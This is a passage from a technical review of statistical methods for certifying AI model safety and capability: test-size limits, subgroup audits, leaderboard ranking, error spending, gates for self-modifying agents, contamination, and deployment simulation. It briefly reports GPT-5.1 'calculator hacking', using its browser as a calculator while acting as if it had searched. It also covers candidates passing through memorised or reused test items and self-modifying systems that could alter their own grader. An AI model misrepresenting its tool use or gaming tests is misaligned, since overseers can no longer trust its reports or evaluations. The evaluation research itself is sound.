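Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study the limits on what any method could achieve. They first consider an evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate on each of m tasks to within a margin ε, where each task has its own distribution of items. If the tasks are unrelated, this takes on the order of m/ε² items. In the proof, a coin toss sets each task's failure rate slightly above or slightly below 50%. Results on one task then give no information about the others, so each needs about 1/ε² items of its own. Estimating only the rate on the worst task also takes on the order of m/ε² items, because the evaluator doesn't know which task that is.

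A 5% bar needs fewer items per task than this proof suggests, because failure rates near 50% are the hardest to estimate. But the total number of items still grows in proportion to the number of unrelated tasks, as it does when each task requires 59 items without a failure.

The positive result applies when the tasks overlap. The evaluator draws items from one common distribution and reuses each result for every task, with a weight equal to the item's probability under that task divided by its probability under the common distribution. The number of items needed is then on the order of

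(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the probability of error. V is called the χ²-radius. It is the average squared difference between a task's weights and 1, taken for the worst task under the best common distribution. For m tasks with no items in common, V is m − 1 and overlap gives no saving. If each task covers half of the same pool of prompts, every weight is 0 or 2, and V is at most 1 however many tasks there are.

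Suppose a developer wants to certify a candidate for 1,000 overlapping groups of users, each of which sends a different half of the prompts in a pool. About 170 random prompts will almost certainly include at least 59 that each group sends. If all 170 responses are harmless, the developer can use the intersection-union test to certify the candidate for all 1,000 groups. If the groups had no prompts in common, the developer would need 59,000 prompts.

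Overlap between tasks also lets us bound failure rates on untested tasks. If a new task differs from a tested one in only 2% of its prompts, its failure rate is at most 2 percentage points higher. A candidate certified below 3% on the tested task is therefore below 5% on the new one. Wu and colleagues use this to cover infinitely many tasks by testing a finite number of them.

Their impossibility result concerns rules that a model should follow on every input. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model correctly adds any two whole numbers up to about a million (20 binary digits each). There are about 1.1 trillion such sums. One model might make no mistakes, while another gets a single block of 275,000 sums wrong, placed at random. A developer who tests a million sums has at most a 25% chance of hitting that block. If the tests miss it, both models give the same results, and no analysis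 of those results can tell them apart.

In general, if T tests and a tolerance of M errors satisfy

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²,

where n is the number of binary digits in the input, no evaluator can reliably count a model's errors to within M. Assuming that the model is small doesn't help, because a simple circuit can check whether the input lies in the block. Wu and colleagues prove this for circuits of limited size and expect it to extend to neural networks. The result covers only evaluators who see a model's answers and not its internals.

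This is consistent with the earlier certificates because the faulty model is wrong on about one sum in four million and easily meets a 5% bar. The developer can certify that the failure rate on random sums is low, but not that the model never fails. That difference matters if an attacker can look for the faulty block.

Finite tests can establish perfect behaviour when a model can fail in only a few ways, each affecting many inputs. The paper's example is a parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among certain digits is odd. Suppose the developer knows that a model computes some parity function, but perhaps on the wrong digits. A model using the wrong digits errs on exactly half of all inputs, so five random tests catch it 97% of the time. Developers have no such assurance about where a real model's errors lie.

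### Auditing subgroups adaptively

Sometimes nobody has divided the inputs into tasks, and the developer fears that the candidate does badly on some unknown kind of prompt. The adaptive audit by Zhou and colleagues addresses this case. At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup, draws one item from it and bets on the result. In the experiments, a subgroup has to make up at least 5% of the inputs to count as a failure mode.

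The first of their two null hypotheses is that no failure mode exists. If that is true, a bet on failure in any subgroup has no expected profit, given all earlier results. The auditor may therefore multiply the evidence across subgroups, even when earlier results determined which ones to test. Bets on the ten items about one document didn't meet this condition.

This can expose a bad subgroup quickly. If an auditor bets on a 10% failure rate against the 5% bar and starts with the privacy domain, they would need about nine items to show that a candidate like Claude Haiku 3.5 misses the bar in that domain. If they drew equally from all ten domains, they would need roughly 65 items to show that it misses the bar on average.

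The opposing null hypothesis is that the auditor will find a failure mode within a budget of m items and keep choosing failing subgroups from then on. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reject this before item m with probability above α, even if the candidate is excellent, because the auditor might still be about to find a failure mode. The audit therefore starts collecting evidence for a pass only at item m. With m = 40 and bets on a 2% failure rate, a candidate with no failures would pass the 5% bar at item 136. The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the developer can run both tests at the full 0.05 level.

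By itself, a pass shows only that the auditor wasn't choosing failing subgroups all the time after item m. It supports the conclusion that no failure mode exists only if the auditor's choices eventually settle on subgroups below the threshold whenever any exist, a condition Zhou and colleagues call asymptotic consistency. Random sampling combined with a predictor that becomes accurate as data accumulate can meet this condition, as can some bandit algorithms. But the theorem describes what happens as the budget grows without limit, so it doesn't determine how large m must be for a particular candidate.

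In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA and simulated models that were less accurate in chemistry. The threshold was 85% accuracy, and each audit could use at most 250 questions. An auditor who knew the failing group needed only 15 to 25 questions to detect the problem. An adaptive auditor, which used the text of the questions to learn where failures were likely, detected the problem more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan. Auditors with fixed plans often passed a model that had a real failure mode. No method reported a failure mode when the simulated model had none.

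The best version of the test also allowed for the time the auditor needs to learn which subgroup is failing. Early bets on subgroups that are not failing lose money, and a single continuous game would carry that loss forward. This version therefore divided the starting dollar among games that begin at different times, so that some of the money is still unbet when the auditor finds the failing subgroup.

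Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to draw more items from the inaccurate categories without seeing the category labels, and it needed less time than the fixed plans to show that the system fell below the 83% threshold on some of the data. All the learning auditors were automatic, so it is still unknown how well human red-teamers would do.

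The definition of a failure mode is also strict, because a subgroup can be any set of inputs, even one nobody could describe. If the clinical system always gives the same answer to the same input, the 12% of cases where it disagreed with the annotators form a subgroup with an accuracy of zero. No auditor could identify exactly those cases in advance, so in practice a pass can cover only subgroups that the auditor can recognise from the inputs.

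A developer who wants to cover every subgroup can do so without a sophisticated auditor, by certifying a stricter bar on all prompts together. If a candidate fails less than 0.25% of all prompts, its failure rate is below 5% in any subgroup that makes up at least 5% of them, even if that subgroup contains every failure. Certifying the 0.25% bar takes 1,197 random prompts with no failures.

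## Candidates that share questions or learn from earlier tests

A developer with twenty candidates usually tests them all on the same items, so an easy sample raises every candidate's score, but the earlier guarantees still hold. If the candidates are checkpoints saved during training, they arrive one at a time and their total number is unknown at the start, which only requires dividing the error level differently. If the developer reads early results before building later versions, however, the test items influence the candidates, and every correction described so far can fail.

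### All candidates answer the same items

Suppose all twenty candidates have a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and each passes the fixed 200-item test if it fails at most 4 items. Any one candidate passes 2.6% of the time. With separate items for each candidate, at least one of the twenty passes 41% of the time, and usually only one does. If the candidates share the items and are so similar that they fail on the same ones, all twenty pass 2.6% of the time, and otherwise none does. The average number of false certificates is 0.53 in both cases.

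Bonferroni, e-Holm and e-BH remain valid when candidates share questions because they don't require independence. But the errors come in groups. Under the Bonferroni limit of 400, twenty identical bad candidates have at most a 0.25% chance of a false certificate, and if one gets it, all twenty do. With e-BH, an average false share of 5% could mean a 5% chance that the whole list is false. A developer who keeps a second certified candidate as a fallback therefore gains little protection if both passed on the same questions.

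The order of testing also matters. Suppose the developer runs candidate A on the whole list, then runs candidate B, a near copy of A, on the same list. A's failures show which items B will probably fail. If the developer bets nothing on those items, the evidence for B rarely falls, and B can earn a certificate however bad it is. The developer can prevent this by fixing the bets on each item before any candidate answers it.

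### Rank confidence sequences

Khosravi and Huo designed their method for leaderboards on which all models answer the same items. It starts with one betting game for each ordered pair of models. In the game for "A is better than B", gamblers win money when A outscores B on an item, lose money when B outscores A, and break even when the two tie. Each game has five gamblers, who stake between 3% and 50% of their money on each item, and the average of their money is the evidence for that pair.

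The method then considers every possible ranking of the models, including ties. If a ranking is true, certain games can't be profitable on average. The method averages the money in those games and discards the ranking when the average reaches 1/α, or 20. This average is still an e-process, so the true ranking has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded. The leaderboard reports only what holds in every remaining ranking. Three models have 13 possible rankings, and the method has to discard the eight that put B level with or above A before it can report that A is better than B.

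Eight models already have 545,835 possible rankings, so Khosravi and Huo offer a shortcut for longer lists. It certifies a comparison between two models when their direct evidence plus indirect evidence through third models reaches M(M − 1)/α, where M is the number of models. At α = 0.05, the threshold for 395 models is about 3.1 million, but its logarithm is only five times that of 1/α, which is 20.

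In their simulation of six tied models with 200 looks at the data, the new method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs. Standard rank intervals did so in 30% of runs when based on an exact test and 51% when based on a normal approximation. With a single planned look, those two rates were only 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated looks caused the excess errors.

However, exact ties are the hardest case. When neighbouring models differed by 0.4 percentage points, the standard methods had error rates of 4.6% and 11.7%, and the new one had a rate of 0.2%. A leaderboard without close ties should therefore have lower error rates than the headline figures, though the operator can't know in advance whether it has any close ties.

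Khosravi and Huo also replayed the recorded answers of 395 models from a January 2024 snapshot of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Halfway through MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method had certified 86% of the true differences between pairs of models, but only 50% of those among the twenty highest-scoring models.

Deciding whether each of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the answers in a full MMLU run, because most models are far from third place and the operator can stop testing each one as soon as its status is settled. Doing the same for only the twenty best models took 31% of a full run. In a simulation, testing used 22% of a full evaluation when models could stop individually, compared with 84% when all had to stop together.

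Stopping each candidate separately saves items against a fixed bar too. Sharing items has a further benefit for ranking, because the difficulty of the items can cancel out when two candidates are compared with each other. It can't cancel out when a candidate is compared with a fixed bar, which is a constant. Suppose two candidates have true failure rates of 1% and 1.2%. If their failures are unrelated, a betting test needs about 32,500 shared items on average to show which is better. If the weaker one fails on every item the stronger one fails, plus a few others, about 2,200 are enough.

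The ranking method can still certify candidates against a bar if the developer adds an imaginary candidate that scores exactly 0.95 on every item. Any model certified as better than this one has a failure rate below 5%. But the correction covers all 420 ordered pairs instead of twenty candidates, so without indirect evidence the limit is 8,400 instead of 400. With the usual bet on a 2% failure rate, certification takes 291 clean items instead of 193, so the extra testing is worthwhile only if the developer also wants the ranking.

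A benchmark can also be run several times, because models and graders don't always give the same output. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, apply e-Holm to comparisons between models after each complete run. Their guarantee allows any dependence between the models but requires the runs to be independent. Different random seeds don't ensure independence if the runs share a cache or a source of randomness in the grader, and nobody can tell from the table of scores whether the runs are independent. The certificates cover only the items in the benchmark, not unseen ones.

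### Candidates that arrive one after another

Khosravi and Huo require a fixed list of models, since adding a model changes the ranks of the others. With a fixed 5% bar, adding a candidate doesn't affect whether the others meet it, but it does create another chance of a false certificate. Using the Bonferroni correction requires knowing the number of candidates in advance, which the developer of a training run may not know.

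Error spending solves this by giving each candidate a smaller level than the one before, so that the levels never add up to more than 0.05. One choice for candidate j is

α_j = 0.05 × 6 / (π²j²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the levels never add up to more than 0.05, however many candidates arrive. The first candidate gets 0.0304, or 61% of that 0.05, and needs evidence of 33. The tenth gets 0.000304 and needs 3,290. In the running example, the first needs 113 clean items and the tenth 261. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% needs about 288 items on average if it comes first and 667 if it comes tenth.

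The table compares the number of clean items per candidate under this schedule and three others. The schedule in the third column divides 0.05 by j(j + 1). The one in the fourth allows at most twenty candidates and makes the levels proportional to 1/j.

| Candidate | 6/(π²j²) | 1/(j(j + 1)) | 1/j, at most 20 | Equal shares for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 113 | 119 | 138 | 193 |
| 2nd | 157 | 154 | 160 | 193 |
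| 5th | 216 | 206 | 190 | 193 |
| 10th | 261 | 248 | 212 | 193 |
| 20th | 306 | 291 | 234 | 193 |
| 100th | 409 | 393 | – | – |

The developer has to fix each candidate's level α_j before seeing that candidate's results, and count every candidate tested, including those that failed. They may use earlier results to build the next candidate if they test it on fresh items, because a bad candidate then still passes with probability at most α_j, whatever happened before.

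Screening checkpoints before certification reduces the number of certification items needed. If the developer first tries a hundred checkpoints on separate development items and sends only five to the certification test, the last one tested needs 216 clean items instead of 409.

### Gates for systems that modify themselves

Error spending is also part of recent proposals for AI systems that change their own code, prompts or training. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The system freezes a proposed new version, runs it and the current version on the same fresh items, and bets that the new one scores higher. It adopts the new version when the evidence reaches 1/α_k, where k counts the tests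 so far. If the levels α_k add up to at most δ, the probability of ever adopting a version that isn't an improvement is at most δ. The system must not be able to alter the grader, the test data or the record of spent error.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that chooses settings for numerical integration, with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 proposals each. The program's score was the share of 36 problems that it solved accurately enough. Without the gate, the program adopted every change that looked better on eight problems, and 76.5% of runs included at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the gate, no runs did, and the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but testing took about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 0.05 test for each change, with no correction across rounds, also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the gate. Under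 a stricter accuracy requirement, the program made no errors even without the gate.

In simulations with noisier scores, the correction across rounds cut the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. It also lowered the final score in all four settings, because the gate rejected more good changes. Almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, so it gave little protection against harm.

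Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier through two rounds of proposals. The gate accepted the first new version, which was 11.9 percentage points more accurate on 25,000 paired draws. It rejected the second, which scored 0.4 points higher on the development images but showed no gain in the confirmation test. They describe this as a demonstration that the procedure runs, since two decisions can't show how often it errs over a long series. They haven't proved that the system will keep finding improvements or avoid rare catastrophic failures. If the tasks change over time, the guarantee needs a new argument.

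They do prove that if the levels have a finite sum and the evidence from each test is bounded, this kind of gate accepts a finite expected number of changes, so the system eventually stops changing. The same thing happens in the running example. With at most 200 items per candidate, the best possible p-value is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.000035, so no candidate after the 29th can pass under the 6/(π²j²) schedule. The developer can avoid this by giving later candidates more items, and even the thousandth needs only 557 clean items.

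*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on this gate for an agent that edits its own prompts and tools. Such edits can change the tasks and data that the agent sees next. Sengupta adds a correction for this and conjectures, but does not prove, that the published guarantees still hold. The live coding experiments omitted the gate because it took too long, so their results aren't evidence that it works.

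A developer may prefer to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad, much as with the false discovery rate. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, do this with a gate named TRUST. Each test's level is a base amount multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far. If R updates have already passed and the next one to pass is bad, it makes up at most 1/(R + 1) of the final list. A bad update's probability of passing at that point is at most R + 1 times the base amount, so its expected contribution to the bad share is at most the base amount. The base amounts add up to no more than the permitted share. With the schedule above, this reduces the number of clean items the tenth candidate needs from 261 to 187 if the first nine have all passed.

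TRUST also allows small losses. In the experiments, an update counted as bad only if it lost at least 10 percentage points, and the permitted share of bad updates was 30%. Agents revised themselves for 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two language models. When a gate accepted every update with a higher validation score, an average of 46% of the accepted updates were not improvements. TRUST reduced this share to 2.8%, much better than its guarantee requires.

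In the same experiments, two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted only three updates in total, partly because one of them uses a crude test based on Hoeffding's inequality. With 200 items and a level of 0.0304, such a test requires an observed gain of almost 19 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show how the newer betting version would have done.

These gates certify that a model improves on its predecessor, not that it clears a fixed bar. A model whose failure rate falls from 20% to 12% over ten certified updates still misses a 5% bar. The Statistical Gödel Machine would also refuse a version with a 2% failure rate, which meets that bar, if the current version fails 1% of the time. If a gate tolerates losses, they can add up, because each candidate is compared with the latest version. Three updates that each raise the failure rate by just under one percentage point can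 take it from 3% to nearly 6%. Wu and colleagues cite research on medical software in which this drift is known as bio-creep. A fixed bar prevents it because the standard doesn't change with each update. A developer who wants both guarantees can require each candidate to pass both tests, with no further correction.

### When test results shape later candidates

Error spending assumes fresh items for each candidate. Suppose instead that every version of a model takes the same test, which has ten topics with 20 prompts each, and that the first version fails 5% of the time on every topic. After each test, the developer sees the number of failures per topic and retrains the model on one topic that had any. Retraining changes which prompts the model fails but leaves its failure rate at 5%. Each retraining has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of leaving no failures on that topic's 20 prompts, and the developer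 then moves on to another topic. After an average of 18 retrainings, the model passes all 200 prompts, but its true failure rate is still 5%.

If this is the nineteenth version, error spending requires a p-value of at most 0.000084. The usual formula gives 0.000035, so the model passes. But 0.000035 isn't a valid p-value for this model, because the formula assumes a 5% chance of failure on every item, and the developer already knew that the model would pass the prompts on the untouched topics. A correction for many candidates divides the error level among their tests, so it works only if each test is valid.

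In the extreme case, a model is trained on the test items themselves. A model that has memorised 200 test items reaches evidence of about 500, above the Bonferroni limit for twenty candidates, however badly it behaves outside the test. Testing it on more items from the same set only adds to the false evidence.

TRUST allows for some reuse by testing reused items against a stricter limit. The size of the allowance is an assumption about how much reuse can make a bad candidate look better, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't determine its exact value. In one of their settings, accepted updates that were no improvement fell from 23% without the allowance to zero with a large one, though this comes from only five runs. For a 5% bar, an allowance of two percentage points means testing reused items against 3%, which raises the number of clean items needed from 97 to 293. A modest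 allowance isn't enough if the model has memorised the items.

### Fresh items, limited feedback and sealed tests

The safest remedy is to use new items for every candidate. For twenty candidates under the Bonferroni limit, that takes at least 3,860 different items, and experts may have to write each one. A large secret pool makes this easier. Wu and colleagues freeze the candidate and then draw items at random from a fixed pool, and some items may come up again. The certificate then applies to the failure rate on the pool, which slowly becomes less informative as the developer learns what the pool contains. If 200 of 10,000 items have leaked, a model that handles those perfectly and fails 5% of the rest has a failure rate of 4.9% on the pool. Once half have leaked, a model that handles those perfectly and fails 10% of the rest has a failure rate of 5% on the pool.

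An outside evaluator can also reuse a secret test if the developer learns very little from each result. Suppose the developer learns only whether each candidate passed, and stops at the first certificate. Until then, every result is a refusal, so the tenth candidate is whatever the developer would build after nine refusals, regardless of which items are in the test. Since the items haven't influenced any of the candidates, the evaluator can use the same 193 items to test all twenty.

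If the developer continues after a certificate, each verdict doubles the number of possible histories. Over twenty rounds, the developer could submit any of about a million candidates, and a Bonferroni correction has to cover them all. The number of items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so 543 clean items are enough. The table gives the result for other kinds of feedback.

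| What the developer learns after each test | Items | Different clean items needed for 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Fresh for each candidate | 3,860 |
| Only refusals, stopping at the first certificate | Reused | 193 |
| Pass or fail | Reused | 543 |
| Best failure rate so far, in whole percentage points | Reused | 670 |
| Exact number of failures | Reused | about 5,300 |

The fourth row is based on the Ladder mechanism, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The organisers announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. The row assumes a margin of one point, a starting rate of 10%, and no submissions after the first certificate. Announcing exact counts would reveal so much that, by this argument, reusing questions would take more items than fresh tests would.

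The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, suits developers who have their own development items. The developer reports a score on those items, and the evaluator compares it with the score on the secret items. If the two roughly agree, the evaluator repeats the developer's number, which reveals almost nothing about the secret items. If they differ, the evaluator gives the secret score with random noise added, and retires the test after a set number of such answers. The noise is a drawback when the bar is strict, since an error of one percentage point is a fifth of a 5% limit.

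All these methods make it harder to fix a model, because the developer can't read the responses that failed. They also fail if the items leak. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, notes that hidden tests can leak through intrusions or repeated measurements, and that perhaps only large institutions can keep them fresh. Sending items to a closed model also reveals them to the company that runs it. Evaluators can encrypt published test files, or insert marker strings that later reveal whether a model was trained on those files. Researchers have also built a way to run a model on encrypted items, so the model's owner never sees them.

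### Judging a model that may have seen the test

Talwar asks what an evaluator can still learn if the model may have trained on every test item. The evaluator has a random sample of inputs with correct answers and sees the model's outputs on them, but knows nothing about how the developer built the model. Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is possible only if a small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all use. The argument compares a model that behaves well on every input with one that gives the same answers on the sample but behaves badly on all other inputs. The evaluator has to give both the same score, so the error for at least one of them is at least half the difference between their true scores.

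When a few inputs make up nearly all use, contamination is harmless. Talwar gives the example of a transit company's chatbot. Many users will ask it the price of a monthly pass, and a memorised answer serves them well if it is correct. If 500 questions account for 97% of a chatbot's traffic and it handles all of them safely, its overall failure rate is at most 3%, even if it was trained on all 500.

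Certifying a model against a strict bar requires testing rare inputs too. In a collection of Reddit comments that Talwar cites, the 10,000 most common words cover nearly 93% of all word occurrences, and the 100,000 most common cover nearly 99%. An evaluator who tested a text-to-speech system on only the first 10,000 could not certify a 5% bar, because the untested words make up more than 7% of use. The problem is probably worse for harmful requests, because an attacker can deliberately look for unusual wordings.

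Contamination is also a bigger problem for a fixed bar than for a ranking. Talwar cites research in which image classifiers scored noticeably lower on new images than on the old benchmark but stayed in largely the same order. A developer who only wants the best of several similarly contaminated models may still choose well, but inflated scores can put all of them above a fixed bar.

A modest number of fresh items with known answers solves the problem. Talwar also studies fresh inputs without answers, which are often cheaper. For some simple functions, an evaluator can work out what a model should answer on one input from its answers on others. For example, a parity function's answers to two related inputs determine its answer to a third, so an evaluator can spot an isolated memorised answer. Shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question applies the same idea more loosely. The theory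 covers only narrow classes of functions, and nobody has shown that it works for a chatbot's general behaviour.

Safety tests have an advantage here because they often need no answer key. A grader can judge whether a response is harmful by reading it, so a fresh prompt is enough to produce a valid score. The developer's main difficulty is then collecting prompts that represent future use and are new to the model.

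## Which bars real test budgets can support

The number of fresh prompts a developer needs depends mostly on how strict the bar is. In a fixed test at the 0.05 level, a candidate with no failures needs about 3/p0 prompts to pass when p0 is small, so a bar ten times as strict takes ten times as many.

| Bar | Clean items needed | Items needed if one may fail | True failure rate that gives a 90% chance of a clean pass |
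|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 0.18% |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 0.035% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 0.0035% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 0.00035% |

To be likely to pass a strict bar, a candidate also needs a true failure rate far below it. For a 90% chance of finishing the test without a failure, that rate must be about 1/28 of the bar. If the test allows one failure, a rate of about 1/9 of the bar gives the same chance of passing.

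The average number of items a betting test needs also grows with 1/p0. If the bets are on a failure rate two fifths of the bar, as in the running example, a clean candidate needs 97 items for a 5% bar and about 50,000 for a 0.01% bar. Correcting for twenty candidates doubles the number of clean items a fixed test requires, so certifying all twenty below 0.01% takes at least 1.2 million responses.

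### Bars and sample sizes in practice

Some release tests have a numerical bar but no error level. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes how one company decides whether to release new versions of a marketing chatbot. A version must pass at least 95% of its safety tests, which is the 5% bar of the running example, and meet four other requirements. The company compares the observed rate directly with the bar. Its test set grew from 59 to 133 scenarios, only some of which test safety. Even if all 133 tested safety, a version with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass the safety requirement half the time. The gate did catch two badly broken versions, but it caught them because they had stopped citing sources.

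OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include failure rates on "Challenging Prompts". These are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares these rates with those in ordinary ChatGPT use. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violent content in 16.9% of its responses to the challenging prompts and 0.0137% of its responses to ordinary users. It therefore misses a 5% bar on the challenging prompts. For ordinary traffic, a 5% bar is far too lenient to be informative, since the model meets even a 0.05% bar there.

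OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biology and chemistry, in which new AI abilities could create risks of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on this version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. Without one, nobody can calculate how much testing is enough. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for legal requirements in California and the European Union, it said the older document was still the foundation of its approach.

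The UK AI Security Institute tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to attack. Its 2026 results include 3 successes in 10 runs and 6 in 10. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For 3 successes, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, the usual exact method, runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. For 6 successes, the interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The two results are also compatible with equal ability, since Fisher's exact test, a standard test of the difference, gives a p-value of 0.37.

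Ten runs can be enough to show that an agent has a capability, but they are far too few to rule it out. If all ten fail, success rates of up to 26% are still possible at 95% confidence.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI has far more ordinary conversations than cyber-range runs. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, from users who allow this use of their data. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next response. An automatic grader checks the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or deceiving the user about the use of tools. They use the share of responses that show each kind to forecast its rate after release.

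The researchers also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be and still be found. For GPT-5.4, they sampled about 700,000 responses from real use after the release. They assumed that at most ten new kinds existed and that their audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that occurs in 1 in 35,000 responses (0.00286%) appears 20 times on average in such a sample and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds. The same calculation would apply to simulated responses before a release.

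For a single kind of failure defined in advance, 700,000 clean responses would certify a rate below 0.0004%, about seven times stricter than the bound for failures that nobody has defined. The calculation for undefined failures also assumes that the audit finds every kind of failure that appears ten times, and there is little evidence that it does. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because it is one fairly common behaviour.

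Across 60 of the forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the Challenging Prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

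Forecasts that correlate well with actual rates can still be too inaccurate for certification. The forecast for harassment by GPT-5.4 was 36.5 per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 63.4. A developer who relied on that forecast with a bar of 0.05% (50 per 100,000) would have certified a model that missed the bar. For calculator hacking, the forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. More simulated responses would not have corrected this error, because it came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. The researchers say they have since fixed what they suspect was the main cause.

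A developer could allow for such errors by holding the simulated rate to a stricter bar. Certifying a model against a 0.01% bar while allowing for a 21-fold error takes about 629,000 clean simulated responses, so 700,000 would be just enough. But 21-fold is only the largest error observed for GPT-5.4, not a proven maximum.

A simulation of a million conversations will probably miss much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, as is done when benchmark questions have unequal chances of being asked. This helps only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

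### Searching the tree of possible responses

When failures are rare, nearly all sampled responses are harmless. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for the harmful ones instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. All the possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of any response is the product of the probabilities along its branch.

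Suppose the search reaches a harmful sentence through three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.5. The model produces this sentence with a probability of 0.0001, so its rate of harm on this prompt is at least 0.01%. A response that is already harmful stays harmful whatever follows, so the search can count the whole branch without exploring it further. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful branches gives a lower bound that is certain for that prompt, judge and choice of sampling settings.

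To find these branches quickly, the method compares the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. It then favours fairly probable branches whose activations point in the harmful direction. If this guide is poor, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still correct.

In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best lower bound on the rate of harmful responses was about 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same budget produced roughly 70 to 95 short responses, none of them harmful, which gave an upper limit of 4% to 5%. The true rate could be anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

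The method can show that a model misses a bar, but it can't certify that a model meets one. It proves that this model misses a bar of 1 in 10 million on this prompt, but the model could still meet every bar in the table above. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that a model cannot be certified as safe, which follows only if the bar is zero. To certify a 5% bar this way, the search would have to find harmless responses whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A chatbot can word a refusal in so many ways that a search will rarely get close to that total.

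Any errors the judge makes also carry over to the bound. In this experiment the judge was a short list of forbidden words, so a refusal that mentioned one would count as harmful. A certificate also needs a rate over a population of prompts, which Nazeri and colleagues leave to future work.

### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a far stricter certificate. They take their limit from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. A public authority would first fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate is below the limit. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system but report no measurements.

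They suggest calculating the number of items from Hoeffding's inequality. Even with no failures, showing at 99% confidence that a rate is below δ then takes

log(100) / (2δ²)

items. For δ = 10⁻⁹ this is about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years at a million items per second. The exact binomial calculation is much less wasteful but still requires 4.6 billion items without a failure. Moreover, these figures are for a limit per image, and the aviation limit is per hour. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the limit per image might have to be stricter still.

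The proposal looks practical only because it assumes that scores follow a particular distribution. It relies on *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), a tool for testing image classifiers. The tool makes many slightly altered copies of an image and, for each, records the highest confidence that the classifier gives to any wrong label. The classifier fails on a copy if this score exceeds a threshold. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate the failure rate from their mean and standard deviation without seeing a failure. A threshold six standard deviations above the mean corresponds to a failure rate of about one in a billion.

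With 1,000 samples from a normal distribution, however, the highest score is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate beyond that point is an extrapolation. If one alteration in a million makes the classifier fail outright, its failure rate is 1,000 times the limit, but 1,000 samples will include no such alteration 99.9% of the time. Levy and Katz check the scores with a normality test that is sensitive to extreme values, but this test can't detect a failure that isn't in the sample.

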